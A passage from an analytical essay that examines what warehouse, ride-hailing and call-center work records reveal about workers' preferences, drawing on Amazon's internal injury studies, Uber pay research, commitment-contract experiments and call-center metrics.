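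The Soteria team asked to keep speed-related discipline suspended while it continued its research, and apparently also to test more flexible time off at selected sites. Senior leaders refused and, according to the team's August 2020 report, wanted narrower measures that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then examined what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". In one calculation, pickers' rates could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour with no more injuries if Amazon also filled every position, increased unpaid time off by more than 600 percent and issued far more warnings.

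How fast people worked during the suspension would be the most useful evidence of their preferences, but the committee gives no figure for it. Amazon could probably calculate one, because the Soteria data included the number of items each employee processed per hour. The closest evidence is that idle time rose after Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March, two weeks before it paused the warnings. The team thought workers were using the freedom to break up long stretches at high speed. We would expect this from people who had been working faster than they liked, but the disruption of those weeks could also have added idle time, and idle time doesn't measure how fast people worked between pauses.

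The leaders' refusal is also indirect evidence. They apparently expected work to slow down without warnings, which would happen only if the threat was responsible for some of the usual pace. But they may have been wrong, and even if they were right, their concern doesn't show how much of the pace came from the threat.

Even a published figure would be hard to interpret. Unlimited time off began in the same month, so the people who still came in may have differed from the usual workforce. Managers also issued more warnings for behavior, attendance and safety while they couldn't issue them for speed, so a picker might reasonably have doubted that slow work was now safe. However, Amazon changed the threat again later:

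| Period | Who could receive an automatic warning for slow work |
|---|---|
| Before March 2020 | Slowest 5 percent |
| March to October 2020 | Nobody |
| From October 2020 | Slowest 3 percent |
| By September 2024 | Slowest 5 percent |

The return from 3 to 5 percent, whenever it happened, probably did not coincide with an upheaval like the one in March 2020. A researcher with the company's data could compare workers near the bottom of the ranking, who were affected by the change, with workers near the top, who had little to fear under either rule. If only the first group sped up, the threat of losing their jobs would be the most likely reason.

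### Amazon's case against Soteria

Amazon says it never used Soteria, because its own economists found the method unsound. In 2022 it asked a second internal team, Core AI, to review the work. That team found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. In its data, faster workers had fewer injuries, and those averaging 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those averaging 100. The team suggested that some workers are both less skilled and more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty". Austin Nichols, an economist on the team, later testified that Soteria had failed to control for other factors, and he rejected its conclusion that pausing discipline had reduced injuries.

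Nichols's objection is serious because so much changed in March 2020. Core AI's analysis has similar problems, as its report partly acknowledges. The team knew how fast people worked but not how fast they were supposed to work, so it couldn't test whether demanding targets cause injuries. It also couldn't follow workers over time to see whether they were slow before they got hurt or only afterwards. A Pennsylvania worker who had injured his shoulder told the committee that his pace had fallen from 212 picks an hour to 55. In Core AI's data, he would have appeared as a slow worker with an injury. Someone inferring preferences from his log might mistake his slower pace for a preference.

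The committee adds that Core AI assessed only one of Soteria's proposals, to slow the robots, and did so two years after leaders had rejected the others on grounds of productivity. But a Washington State judge who heard evidence about Soteria ruled that regulators had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal. The company also points out that its US recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster. However, it attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers, so the trend is weak evidence about what happens when an individual picker speeds up.

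### Project Elderwand's limit

Around 2021, another Amazon team ran Project Elderwand, a study of back injuries among pickers in warehouses with robots. The team put the safe limit at 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent.

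The team may have reached that estimate by simply assuming that risk falls in proportion to repetitions, since 1,940 is also 19.1 percent below 2,398. It also estimated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. If both estimates refer to the same kind of risk, the second implies a reduction of only 3 or 4 percent.

The team proposed software that would stop assigning work to pickers who were going too fast and make them take a break. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial and did not adopt the limit. The company says the trial showed that "the intervention was ineffective". An Amazon witness in the Washington case said the software couldn't enforce the limit for technical reasons. If so, the tool failed to slow pickers down, and the trial could not show whether working more slowly would protect their backs.

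Elderwand is mainly evidence about what is good for pickers, which an observer can't determine from their pace even if they chose it freely. Damage from repeated movement builds up over months, and a picker who feels fine at 2,400 items has no obvious way to know that the company's own specialists had proposed a limit of 1,940. An observer would have to show that she knew about the risk before treating her pace as a decision to accept it.

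### Faster work beside robots

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) reports that warehouses with robots have 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones. The same results appeared in a working paper (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023). The increase in non-severe injuries drew attention in October 2026 through coverage such as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, so the results describe an earlier generation of sites and robots.

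Severe injuries, such as broken bones, are those that make people miss work. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties instead. The two percentages can't be added together because each is measured from a different starting number. Both effects are plausible, since robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, while the workers beside them repeat fewer kinds of movement at a faster pace. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to pace.

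George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at older warehouses, but they also described burnout, "zoning out" and targets that were sometimes two to three times higher. If a picker moves to a robotic site and goes from 120 items an hour to 300, she hasn't necessarily come to like working faster, since she no longer has to walk to the shelves. And if she prefers the new site, she prefers a job that combines less lifting with more repetition and a higher target, so her move can't show whether she would rather have the robots with the old target.

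Robots also leave workers less control over their pace because they bring the shelves to the picker, often one straight after another. The scanner's readings therefore depend partly on the spacing of arrivals, whatever the picker would like. The Soteria team had proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new arrival, but Amazon dropped the planned trial on Core AI's advice.

### Workers who choose a penalty

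Some people want to be penalized for slow work, so a penalty doesn't only distort the evidence about what workers want. The best evidence for this is *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015), a 13-month experiment with full-time data-entry workers at a firm in India. J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India* gives the sample as 102 employees. The firm paid them for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days, a worker could set herself a target. She earned the usual rate per field if she met it, and half that rate for everything she had entered that day if she fell short.

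Economists call such a contract dominated because it never pays more than the ordinary one and sometimes pays less. A worker who wanted only money and comfort would always decline it, yet workers chose a target 36 percent of the time. Choosing one raised their output by 6 percent, about as much as an 18 percent increase in pay per field would.

Kaur and colleagues explain this as a problem of self-control. Suppose an extra hour of hard typing feels as unpleasant to a worker as losing 8 rupees, and would earn her 10 rupees on payday. Before work, the effort and the money are both in the future, and the hour seems worthwhile. By the afternoon, the effort is immediate but the money is days away. If she values delayed money at 70 percent of its face value, the 10 rupees now feel like 7, and she slacks off. Now suppose missing a target would cost her another 5 rupees. The 15 rupees at stake feel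 like 10.50, so she keeps typing. If she foresees this in the morning, she has a reason to choose the target.

The timing of pay supports this explanation. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different paydays and found that output was 8 percent higher on payday than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. Workers whose output rose more than average as payday approached were 49 percent more likely to choose targets. A wish to impress the firm wouldn't obviously explain this pattern. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, since the link between payday effects and choosing targets grew stronger as workers gained experience. However, workers were no more likely to choose targets the evening before than on the morning itself, contrary to the prediction that they would be because temptation should have seemed more distant. The researchers suggest that workers were wary of committing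 themselves in the evening because they didn't yet know about the next day's commute or network speed.

Amazon's rates might help its pickers in the same way, since a picker who has trouble keeping going in the seventh hour might well be glad of a target. Kaur and colleagues raise this possibility for jobs in general. They note that most jobs have minimum requirements backed by the threat of dismissal and that assembly lines prevent people from slowing down, and they suggest that self-control may be part of the reason. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2010) had earlier argued, in *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements*, that many workplace arrangements look different from this point of view.

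But the argument holds only if working harder gets the worker something she wants. The typists in India earned more with every field, and the target helped them get money they already wanted. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's pickers get no bonus or better chance of promotion for a higher rate, apart from small contest prizes at some sites. A picker who meets the rate mainly gains safety from discipline, which she needs only because the company enforces the rate. Some pickers may still enjoy having a number to beat, but that would be a different reason from the one the experiment identified.

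The typists could also turn down a target, and they did about two-thirds of the time. When they accepted one, they set it themselves, risked half a day's earnings rather than the job, and could choose differently the next time the firm made the offer. An employer who imposes a quota applies it both to people who want such pressure and to people who don't. In related work on how firms design jobs, Kaur and colleagues find that workers without self-control problems can end up worse off, because they may have to accept strict incentives or monitoring that suit their coworkers.

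The right to decline also makes the typists' choices informative. Ordinary pay without a target was always available, so a typist who chose a target revealed that she wanted one. Amazon could distinguish pickers who are grateful for a quota from those who dread it by suspending the quota and letting each picker set her own target, with a small penalty for missing it and no other consequence.

Even then, an observer would have to decide which of a worker's choices to treat as her preference, since the typist who asks for a target in the morning would slack off in the afternoon without it. Kaur and colleagues trust the morning choice, which is reasonable for data entry, where the main drawback of continuing to type is tedium. In a warehouse, the afternoon choice may deserve more weight, because a picker who wants to slow down in the eighth hour may have a sore back that she couldn't have predicted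 when she set her target.

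## Ride-hailing and delivery: what logging in and accepting trips show

Unlike Amazon's pickers, Uber drivers can choose which hours to work. A driver can log in for an hour and then stay away for days without being warned. If work records can reveal workers' preferences anywhere, they should do so here. But once she has logged in, she also has to decide whether to accept each trip the app offers. Uber has much more influence over the consequences of refusing a trip than over those of staying home.

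### Choosing the hour

An observer can learn little from an ordinary job about how a worker values particular hours. A shop assistant who works 40 hours a week for $800 shows that she prefers the whole package to her outside option. She might happily give up Tuesday evening and the $20 an hour she earns then, but she can't drop that shift and keep the rest. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, point out that Uber drivers can decide separately whether to work each hour. Suppose a driver works in an hour when she can expect $15 and stays home in an hour when she could expect $25. Her reservation wage was at most $15 in the first hour and more than $25 in the second, so it must have changed by at least $10.

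Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to Uber's records of UberX, its main American service, from September 2015 to April 2016. They kept drivers who had worked in at least 16 of the 36 weeks and limited the main analysis to the 20 cities with the most hours of driving, which left 197,517 drivers. They counted a driver as working in an hour if she had the app on, ready for requests, and spent at least ten minutes fetching or carrying passengers. They assumed that she expected to earn the average for drivers in her city in that hour of that week.

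The drivers often changed their schedules from week to week. Someone who worked a particular three-hour block one week had only a 47 percent chance of working the same block the next week. Fewer drivers also tended to work the hours that paid best, such as 2 a.m. on a Saturday, which suggests that those hours pay well because most people prefer not to work then.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a driver's reservation wage for any hour is her usual level for that time of the week plus three random shocks, which last a week, a day and an hour. Exams might raise a student's reservation wage for a week, and a sick child might raise a parent's for an afternoon. A driver works if her reservation wage is below the pay she expects. The researchers use variation in pay to infer drivers' preferences, as someone studying pickers could use a change in discipline. Variation in pay also lets them measure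 those preferences in dollars and determine how noisy a driver's choices are, provided that the shocks follow the bell curve the model assumes. The shocks were large compared with expected pay, which was around $20 an hour. For the median driver, the standard deviation, or typical size, of the shocks was $6.76 for a week, $9.02 for a day and $12.94 for an hour.

Shocks this large make flexibility valuable. Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour, and her reservation wage is $10 in half of all hours and $28 in the other half, but she can't predict which hours will be which. If she can decide hour by hour, she works only in the $10 hours. Her surplus, which is her pay minus her reservation wage, is $10 in each of those hours, or $5 on average over all hours. If she has to commit in advance, she works every hour at an average reservation wage of $19, and her average surplus is only $1.

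Chen and colleagues calculated the surplus that each driver would get under Uber's terms and under stricter ones at the same rates of pay. The medians were as follows:

| Arrangement | Weekly surplus | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|
| Driver decides hour by hour (Uber) | $154 | 15.3 |
| Driver fixes her hours at the start of each day | $49 | 7.1 |
| Driver fixes her hours at the start of each week | $12 | 2.5 |
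| Driver works a whole eight-hour shift or not at all (taxi-style) | $19 | 3.1 |
| Driver keeps one schedule for a month | $0 | 0 |

They conclude that drivers get more than twice the surplus they would under less flexible arrangements. The drivers constantly used their freedom to choose their hours from day to day, and often gave up good pay to do so, which is very strong evidence that they want that freedom.

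### What the surplus includes

The dollar figures are less secure than that conclusion. Everyone in the sample had already chosen Uber, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such people probably value flexibility more than most workers do. In an experiment they cite, the average applicant for a call-center job would give up little pay for flexibility. The figures are good evidence about Uber drivers in 2016 but not about what warehouse pickers would pay for the same flexibility.

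The comparison also holds pay constant. If a rigid job paid the driver in the example $25 an hour, she would gain $6 an hour from it and prefer it to Uber. Chen and colleagues estimate that the median driver would need a 54 percent raise to commit to her hours each morning. They did not try to predict what pay would be if Uber's arrangement disappeared, and they note that people in conventional jobs can usually call in sick on a very bad day. So the $135 gap between Uber and the taxi-style arrangement is not what a driver would lose each week if Uber began to schedule its drivers.

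Drivers pay for their own fuel, repairs and cars, and the model includes these costs in the reservation wage, which makes them harder to see in the results. A reservation wage of $16 might consist of $10 for the driver's time and $6 for wear on the car. The model measures her surplus correctly if she knows her costs. But if she thinks an hour of driving costs her $3 when it really costs $6, she will drive for $13, and the model will overstate her surplus by $3 an hour. A monthly car payment doesn't affect her reservation wage for a given hour, because she owes it whether or not she drives, so she has to pay it out of her surplus.

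A driver's measured surplus can rise when her outside option gets worse. Suppose the driver in the example loses her day job, and her two reservation wages fall by $5, to $5 and $23. She still works half of all hours at $20, but her average surplus rises from $5 to $7.50, even though she is worse off than before. The increase is correct in one sense, because she would lose more if Uber closed. But a recession could also raise the measured benefit of driving without any improvement in the work. An unexpected bill, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of a shock that sends a driver out to work, could do the same.

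Uber supplied the study's data and employed one of its four authors. Another author was a former employee who still held stock options. The agreement allowed Uber to check that the paper did not misrepresent confidential information, but not to dispute or influence the findings. Other researchers would need Uber's cooperation to repeat the analysis.

In an experiment in April 2016, Uber offered randomly chosen drivers in Orange County, California, 10 percent more pay for three weeks. The model, fitted to other weeks, predicted these drivers' hours about as well as the hours of drivers without the offer. This was a weak test of the model because conditions on the offer reduced the actual raise to about 2.3 percent.

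### Going home after a good day

Suppose a driver goes home at 4 p.m. although she could expect to earn $30 in the next hour. In Chen and colleagues' model, her reservation wage must have risen above $30. But she may have stopped because she had just reached a target of $240 for the day.

This second reading comes from a study of New York cab drivers that Colin Camerer and colleagues published in 1997. *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* (Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri, 2023) describes the cab drivers as working fewer hours on days when the pay was better, apparently because each had a daily income target. Such a target would lower a driver's earnings. A driver with a target of $240 works 8 hours on a day that pays $30 an hour and 12 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour, and makes $480 in total. If she worked 12 hours on the better-paying day and 8 on the other,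 she would make $520 in the same 20 hours.

The economist Henry Farber reexamined the evidence from New York's cabs several times. In papers from 2005 and 2008, he found that drivers became more likely to stop as the day's income grew, but concluded that the result was not robust. According to Chen and colleagues, his analyses showed that only a small fraction of drivers worked less when pay was higher. Tiredness may explain some early stops, since high-earning days usually have few breaks. But in 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô again found signs of income targets after accounting for hours worked, and recent earnings mattered most.

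Unlike the cab studies, Allon and colleagues had data on the pay offered to drivers who stayed at home. Their records, from October 2016 to September 2017, came from a shared-ride company in New York that paid most of its drivers a guaranteed hourly rate and texted them the next day's rates every evening. A smaller share of drivers worked when the offer was $65 an hour than when it was $45, probably because the company made its best offers to people who had stopped turning up. To separate the effect of pay from this targeting, the researchers used the average offer to drivers of other types of vehicle who had made the same decision in the past. Those offers moved with the driver's own offer but, because a separate team set them, should not otherwise have affected her decision.

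After this correction, a higher rate made drivers more likely to work a shift and made them work longer. Higher earnings so far that day had the opposite effect. Both sides of the old dispute may have been partly right, because drivers respond both to the pay for the next hour and to what they have already earned. Longer hours so far made drivers more likely to continue, although tiredness would be expected to make them stop. The pattern was less consistent across days. Before the weekend, drivers who had earned more earlier in the week were more likely to work.

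Allon and colleagues couldn't see drivers' income targets, so they used earnings so far as a substitute. A driver who stops at $240 because she likes round numbers looks the same in these records as one who stops because that covers the rent. Some drivers who stopped may have switched to another app instead of going home. The same license allowed them to drive for three other large companies, and although the researchers accounted for how busy those companies were, they couldn't tell who had switched.

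How we should judge a reminder depends on which of these readings is right. Allon and colleagues mention that Uber constantly shows drivers how close they are to their earnings goals. If a driver quits early on good days out of habit and later regrets it, a nudge to continue may help her. If she has enough money and wants to stop for dinner, the same nudge exploits a weakness. The company can't tell which of these it is doing from records of when she stopped.

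### What an accepted trip shows

A driver who accepts a trip is responding to a particular job at a particular price, so accepting seems an even more precise choice than logging in. But inferring her preferences from it also requires knowing what she expects to lose by refusing, which we can call k. Let p be the pay offered and r the least she would take for the trip if she lost nothing by refusing. She accepts if p + k is at least r.

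Suppose a driver wants at least $12 for a trip, the app offers $9, and she believes that refusing will cost her $4 in worse offers later (k). She accepts, because 9 + 4 is more than 12. An observer who ignores k will conclude that $9 was enough for her. Where refusals are costly, the trips a driver declines are better evidence of what she wants than the trips she takes. If she turns down $9, she must want more than $9 whatever k is, as long as refusing doesn't benefit her in some other way.

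Sometimes the company openly states what drivers lose by declining trips. To get the 10 percent raise in Orange County, drivers had to accept at least 90 percent of the trips Uber offered them. Suppose a 10 percent weekly bonus had the same condition, and a driver had earned $500 and accepted exactly 90 of 100 offers by Sunday night. Declining the next offer would take her below 90 percent and lose her the $50 bonus, so she would accept almost any trip. On Monday, when the count restarts, she might decline the same trip. Her acceptance rate would make her seem agreeable, but it would mostly reflect the bonus rule.

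More often, drivers have to guess. In a workshop with 15 British drivers, reported in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), some suspected that Uber's software sends fewer trips to people who decline them. One described waiting after two refusals and thinking, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". The drivers could not check whether they were right, but the suspicion is enough to change their behavior, just as an exaggerated fear of dismissal is enough to make a picker work faster.

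The time limit on offers adds noise. With a few seconds to answer while driving, many people will follow a rule of thumb, such as declining any pickup more than ten minutes away, even when a particular trip would have suited them. A driver may let an offer lapse because she didn't want the trip or because she was watching the road.

Hidden trip details change what the driver is choosing. Suppose an app offers $9 without giving the destination, and half of such trips take 10 minutes while the other half take 40. A driver who accepts has shown that she will take that gamble, but not that she would knowingly drive 40 minutes for $9, even if her trip turns out to take 40 minutes and the log records that she accepted it at that price. Colorado has passed a law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept. A researcher could compare acceptances there before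 and after the law took effect to estimate how many trips drivers had accepted only because they lacked this information.

Uber also bars British drivers from asking passengers what they paid. One driver in the workshop had learned that he received £32 of a £64 fare. Another recalled that when he complained about such splits, Uber answered that he had seen the price and accepted it by taking the trip. This is an argument from revealed preference. Taking the trip does show that he preferred it at that price to no trip, given the consequences of refusing. But it doesn't show that he accepted the split, because the app never showed it to him.

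Even a delivery worker's route can be misleading. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese couriers whose customers follow them on a live map. Customers tend to take a stationary dot as a sign of laziness, so couriers sometimes choose a route that will look right on the map instead of the most efficient one. An algorithm that learned routes from their location data, as Ziebart and colleagues' did with cab drivers, could wrongly treat routes chosen to avoid complaints as evidence of local knowledge.

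### Uber's pay before and after dynamic pricing

When Chen and colleagues collected their data, Uber calculated fares from a base charge, distance and time, raised them when demand was high, and paid drivers a percentage of the fare. In Britain, Uber took a fixed 25 percent of the fare until it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, starting in London in early 2023. Under this system, it sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

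Binns and colleagues studied the change with data from 258 British drivers, who had used their legal right to request their records from Uber. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. After adjusting for inflation, the researchers compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after:

| Measure | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 |
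| Pay per hour, excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The figure in the first row fell much further than the one in the second because drivers spent more time waiting. In most months since 2023, they waited longer than they carried passengers. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

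Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it exceeded half, while the mean share stayed at 25 percent. The stable mean partly supports a company spokesman, who responded to press reports of very high shares by saying that they don't hold when averaged over a week and that Uber's share had been stable for years. But Uber now takes a larger share of expensive fares and a smaller share of cheap ones, sometimes paying the driver more than the passenger paid, so it can keep more money with the same average share. Binns and colleagues calculate that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70.

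The researchers are cautious about attributing the changes to dynamic pricing, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and comparing one year with the next can't separate these effects. The drivers had volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The changes in how Uber divides fares are more certain, because they follow directly from the new system.

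Dynamic pricing also makes drivers' choices harder to interpret. The method of Chen and colleagues requires drivers to know roughly what an hour will pay. Binns and colleagues tested how useful past experience was by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict the next year's pay. A model trained on 2021 explained 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 did worse in 2023 than always guessing the average. By 2024 a model trained on the previous year worked well again, so drivers could probably relearn the pattern. But a driver who logged in on a Friday evening in 2023 may have been acting on what Fridays used to pay. If pay had since fallen, an observer who assumed she knew the new rates would have underestimated her reservation wage.

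The longer waits also affect which trips drivers accept. If declining a poor trip means another twenty minutes parked at the roadside, drivers will accept worse trips than before, even though their preferences haven't changed.

### Estimating the least a driver will take

A platform can learn a driver's reservation wage much as an economist can, by observing which prices she accepts, but the platform also sets the next price. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) presents an algorithm for doing this. The algorithm first makes random offers, between 40 and 85 percent of what a job is worth to the platform, and records which ones workers accept. It then fits a logit model to these responses, for the whole workforce or for groups with similar preferences, and uses the model to choose the pay that maximizes the platform's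 profit.

In a simplified version with one driver and one trip, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = e^(p − r) / (1 + e^(p − r))

where p is the pay in dollars and r is the pay at which she accepts half the time. This is the picker's formula again, with p − r as the gap between the two options. If the trip is worth $20 to the platform, its expected profit is (20 − p) × P(accept). A higher offer makes acceptance more likely but leaves less profit when she accepts. Suppose one driver has an r of $8 and another has an r of $12. The most profitable offers are:

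| What the platform knows | Offer to the $8 driver | Offer to the $12 driver |
|---|---|---|
| That half its drivers are of each kind, but not which | $12.72 | $12.72 |
| Which driver is which | $10.18 | $13.67 |

Because of what the platform knows, the first driver earns about $2.50 less per trip and the second about $1 more. In both cases the offers are well above r, because the platform can't predict individual answers exactly.

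Now suppose that the first driver would actually want $12 but expects each refusal to cost her $4. Her record will match that of someone who is content with $8, and the platform will offer her $10.18. From its point of view, this isn't an error. It wanted to predict what she would accept, and it has done so correctly for as long as she keeps expecting to lose by refusing. A researcher studying her preferences would need to separate her tastes from her fears, but a company minimizing its costs has no need to. The lowest offers go to the people who can least afford to say no. (Drivers who realize this have a reason to decline trips they would otherwise take, and some do so together.)

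Nouli and colleagues tested their algorithm on real New York taxi requests, but with simulated workers. It did 8 percent better than simpler pay rules when the workers had weak preferences about location and 20 percent better when they had strong ones, largely because it avoided paying more than necessary. These simulations show that the method can work and that a platform would have a reason to use it, but not that any platform does.

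### Whether platforms set pay this way

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) defines the practice as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on such things as location, behavior and demand. Her definition includes decisions about who gets which job, since drivers' hourly pay depends on how long they wait. She compares the practice to shops charging each customer as much as that customer will pay. Dubal argues that it breaks with long-standing ideas of fair wages, and she wants a ban that workers can't waive.

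Dubal's evidence comes from years of fieldwork among drivers. In *The House Always Wins*, she describes a driver called Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. In other weeks he got no such offer, although his friends did. Accounts like his show that Uber offers different terms to different people and that drivers find this bewildering, but they can't show how Uber chooses the terms. In remarks reported in Boston University's *Behind the Myth of Gig Work Benefits*, Dubal said companies don't disclose this, partly because they are always running experiments on pay.

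Uber's chief executive has described something similar as a goal. Binns and colleagues quote him telling investors about targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and "behavioral patterns that they're showing us", so as to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could mean sending airport runs to drivers who like them, which might please everyone, or offering lower pay to drivers who accept it. Uber's public reply about its average share of fares doesn't show which is meant, because the average could stay the same while the differences between drivers' pay grew.

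The evidence is firmer for the company that worked with Allon and colleagues. Its algorithm set each driver's hourly rate partly from her recent work history, as the company confirmed to the researchers. If it saved its best offers for people who had stayed away, as the $65 offers suggest, then its most dependable drivers earned less for the same hour. In the researchers' simulations, a company that tailored its incentives to drivers' habits could keep as many drivers on the road at 30 percent lower cost. But adjusting rates for inactivity is cruder than estimating the lowest rate each driver will accept.

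In the simplest test of Uber's app, two brothers sat in the same room with their apps open. They saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). The test holds time and place constant, but a comparison of two people can't show whether the difference had anything to do with their past choices. A random pay experiment would look the same.

The most direct large test comes from *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a preliminary draft by the economist Jyotsana Kala (2025). Kala uses about 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers, who rejected 26 percent of offers on average. Between March and September 2022, Uber replaced fixed rates per mile and minute with algorithmic pay in one market after another, while some states kept the old system. Kala compares markets that had switched with those that hadn't, and estimates that the change reduced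 drivers' base pay by about $1 a trip, or 6.3 percent. Pay fell further for drivers who rejected fewer offers. A driver whose rejection rate was 10 percentage points lower lost about $14 more a month.

We would expect this pattern if Uber were learning who will work for less, but it could also arise without personal pricing, because the data include only completed trips. Suppose Uber offered every driver the same mix of similar trips, half at $14 and half at $16. A driver who accepted everything would average $15, while one who declined the $14 trips would average $16. Under the old fixed rates, similar trips all paid about the same, so being choosy couldn't have made this difference. Kala's result therefore shows that undemanding drivers lost more under the new system, but not whether Uber sent them worse offers or they accepted more of the low-paying ones.

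Binns and colleagues found that the British drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more trips than the others. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, since a driver who accepts nearly everything may earn less per trip but spend less time waiting, and the British study measured pay per hour. The studies differ on waiting times. Kala estimates that algorithmic pay shortened the gap between trips by 1.68 minutes and cut fares by $2.88, partly by attracting choosier drivers, and so doubts that a complete ban would be wise. In Britain waits grew longer, but the study had no comparison group of drivers still on the old system.

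Uber's records of which offers drivers turned down could settle the question. A researcher with those records could find trips that Uber offered to several drivers in turn, adjust for each driver's distance, and check whether the lowest offers went to the drivers who had accepted the most offers in the past.

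## Call centers: what measured calls show about the people who take them

A call-center agent usually has to take whichever call the software sends her, whereas a ride-hailing driver can decline a trip. Her choices come during the call, when she decides how long to let a customer talk, whether to look for the cause of a problem or patch it, and when to pass it to a colleague. Employers measure the results and often base pay on them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports managers' estimates that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay at one large American software company.

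### How calls become a score

An agent's evaluation usually combines several measures. Besides average handle time, many centers track adherence, the share of a shift an agent spends doing what is scheduled for that minute, such as taking calls or having lunch. Customers also score agents in surveys after the call. A common measure, the net promoter score, is the percentage of customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who wouldn't. Software may add a sentiment score.

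Suppose a center awards up to 25 points for each of these and pays a bonus at 80. An agent with 24 for handle time, 23 for adherence, 15 for customer scores and 20 for sentiment gets 82. So does a slower colleague with the first and third numbers swapped. The total hides the fact that one of them hurries customers and the other takes her time. Even the separate numbers are hard to interpret, because an agent can often meet a target without doing what the employer hoped for:

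| Measure | What the employer wants | How an agent can score well without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average handle time | Problems solved quickly | Transfer difficult callers, or end the call after a partial fix |
| Adherence to schedule | Enough people answering calls at each hour | Rush a caller off the line to start lunch on time |
| Customer score | Customers who got good help | Give refunds too freely, or plead for a top rating |
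| Sentiment score | Patient, friendly conversations | Repeat phrases that the software rates as positive |

A call may be short because the agent solved the problem quickly or because she left it unsolved and the caller will have to ring again. Suppose one agent spends 10 minutes on each call and solves 90 percent of the problems, while another spends 6 minutes and solves half. If unsolved callers ring back and get the same kind of service, the first agent spends about 11 minutes per solved problem and the second spends 12. The second agent's calls are 40 percent shorter, but she spends more time on each problem she solves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best agents ask more questions before offering a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids work on the wrong problem. Managers with little time for coaching often just tell an agent to reduce her handle time, and she can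 do that by asking fewer questions.

Their study also shows that sentiment scores reveal little about how agents feel. They ran sentiment software on the company's customer chats, in which customers regularly swore at agents or typed at them in capitals. The agents' own messages were already very positive on average, but courtesy was part of their job, and the software measured that courtesy. Agents who faced this abuse, many of them working overnight, were unlikely to feel as cheerful as they wrote.

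An agent's average call time also depends on the mix of calls she gets. Suppose half of her calls are password resets that take 4 minutes and half are billing disputes that take 12, for an average of 8. If a chatbot takes over the resets, her average rises to 12 although she is no slower at either kind of call. An observer who knew only the averages might conclude that she had lost interest in working fast. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) raises the possibility that agents could be left with harder, more draining calls while AI scores how they handle them, but describes the Indian evidence on job quality as thin.

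### When cheating seemed safer

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment that a company let economists run on employees who phoned people to ask for donations. The employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could gain by fraudulently claiming pledges that nobody had made. The company checked by calling back some of the supposed donors. To vary the apparent chance of being caught, it changed how many false claims it reported back to its call centers, while it kept measuring the true number.

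Many employees, whom the researchers call "rational cheaters", made more false claims when the company seemed to be catching fewer. Many others didn't respond to the change. Employees who felt that the company was generally unfair and uncaring towards them were more likely to take advantage of it.

Under strict checking, an employee who would never invent a pledge and one who would but fears being caught can have equally clean records. Lowering the apparent risk of being caught distinguishes them, much as suspending discipline can show whether a picker works fast because she likes to or because she fears dismissal. The test was also cleaner than Amazon's pause in warnings, because the company changed the risk deliberately and the change did not coincide with the arrival of a pandemic. Employees who cheated more when it seemed safer had presumably wanted the extra money already, and only their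 opportunity to get it had changed.

The employees who didn't respond to the weaker checks are harder to interpret. Some may have been acting from commitment in Sen's sense, giving up easy money because they thought lying was wrong. But an employee who never made false claims had none for the company to catch, so she may not have noticed the change, and her record doesn't show what she would have done if she had known.

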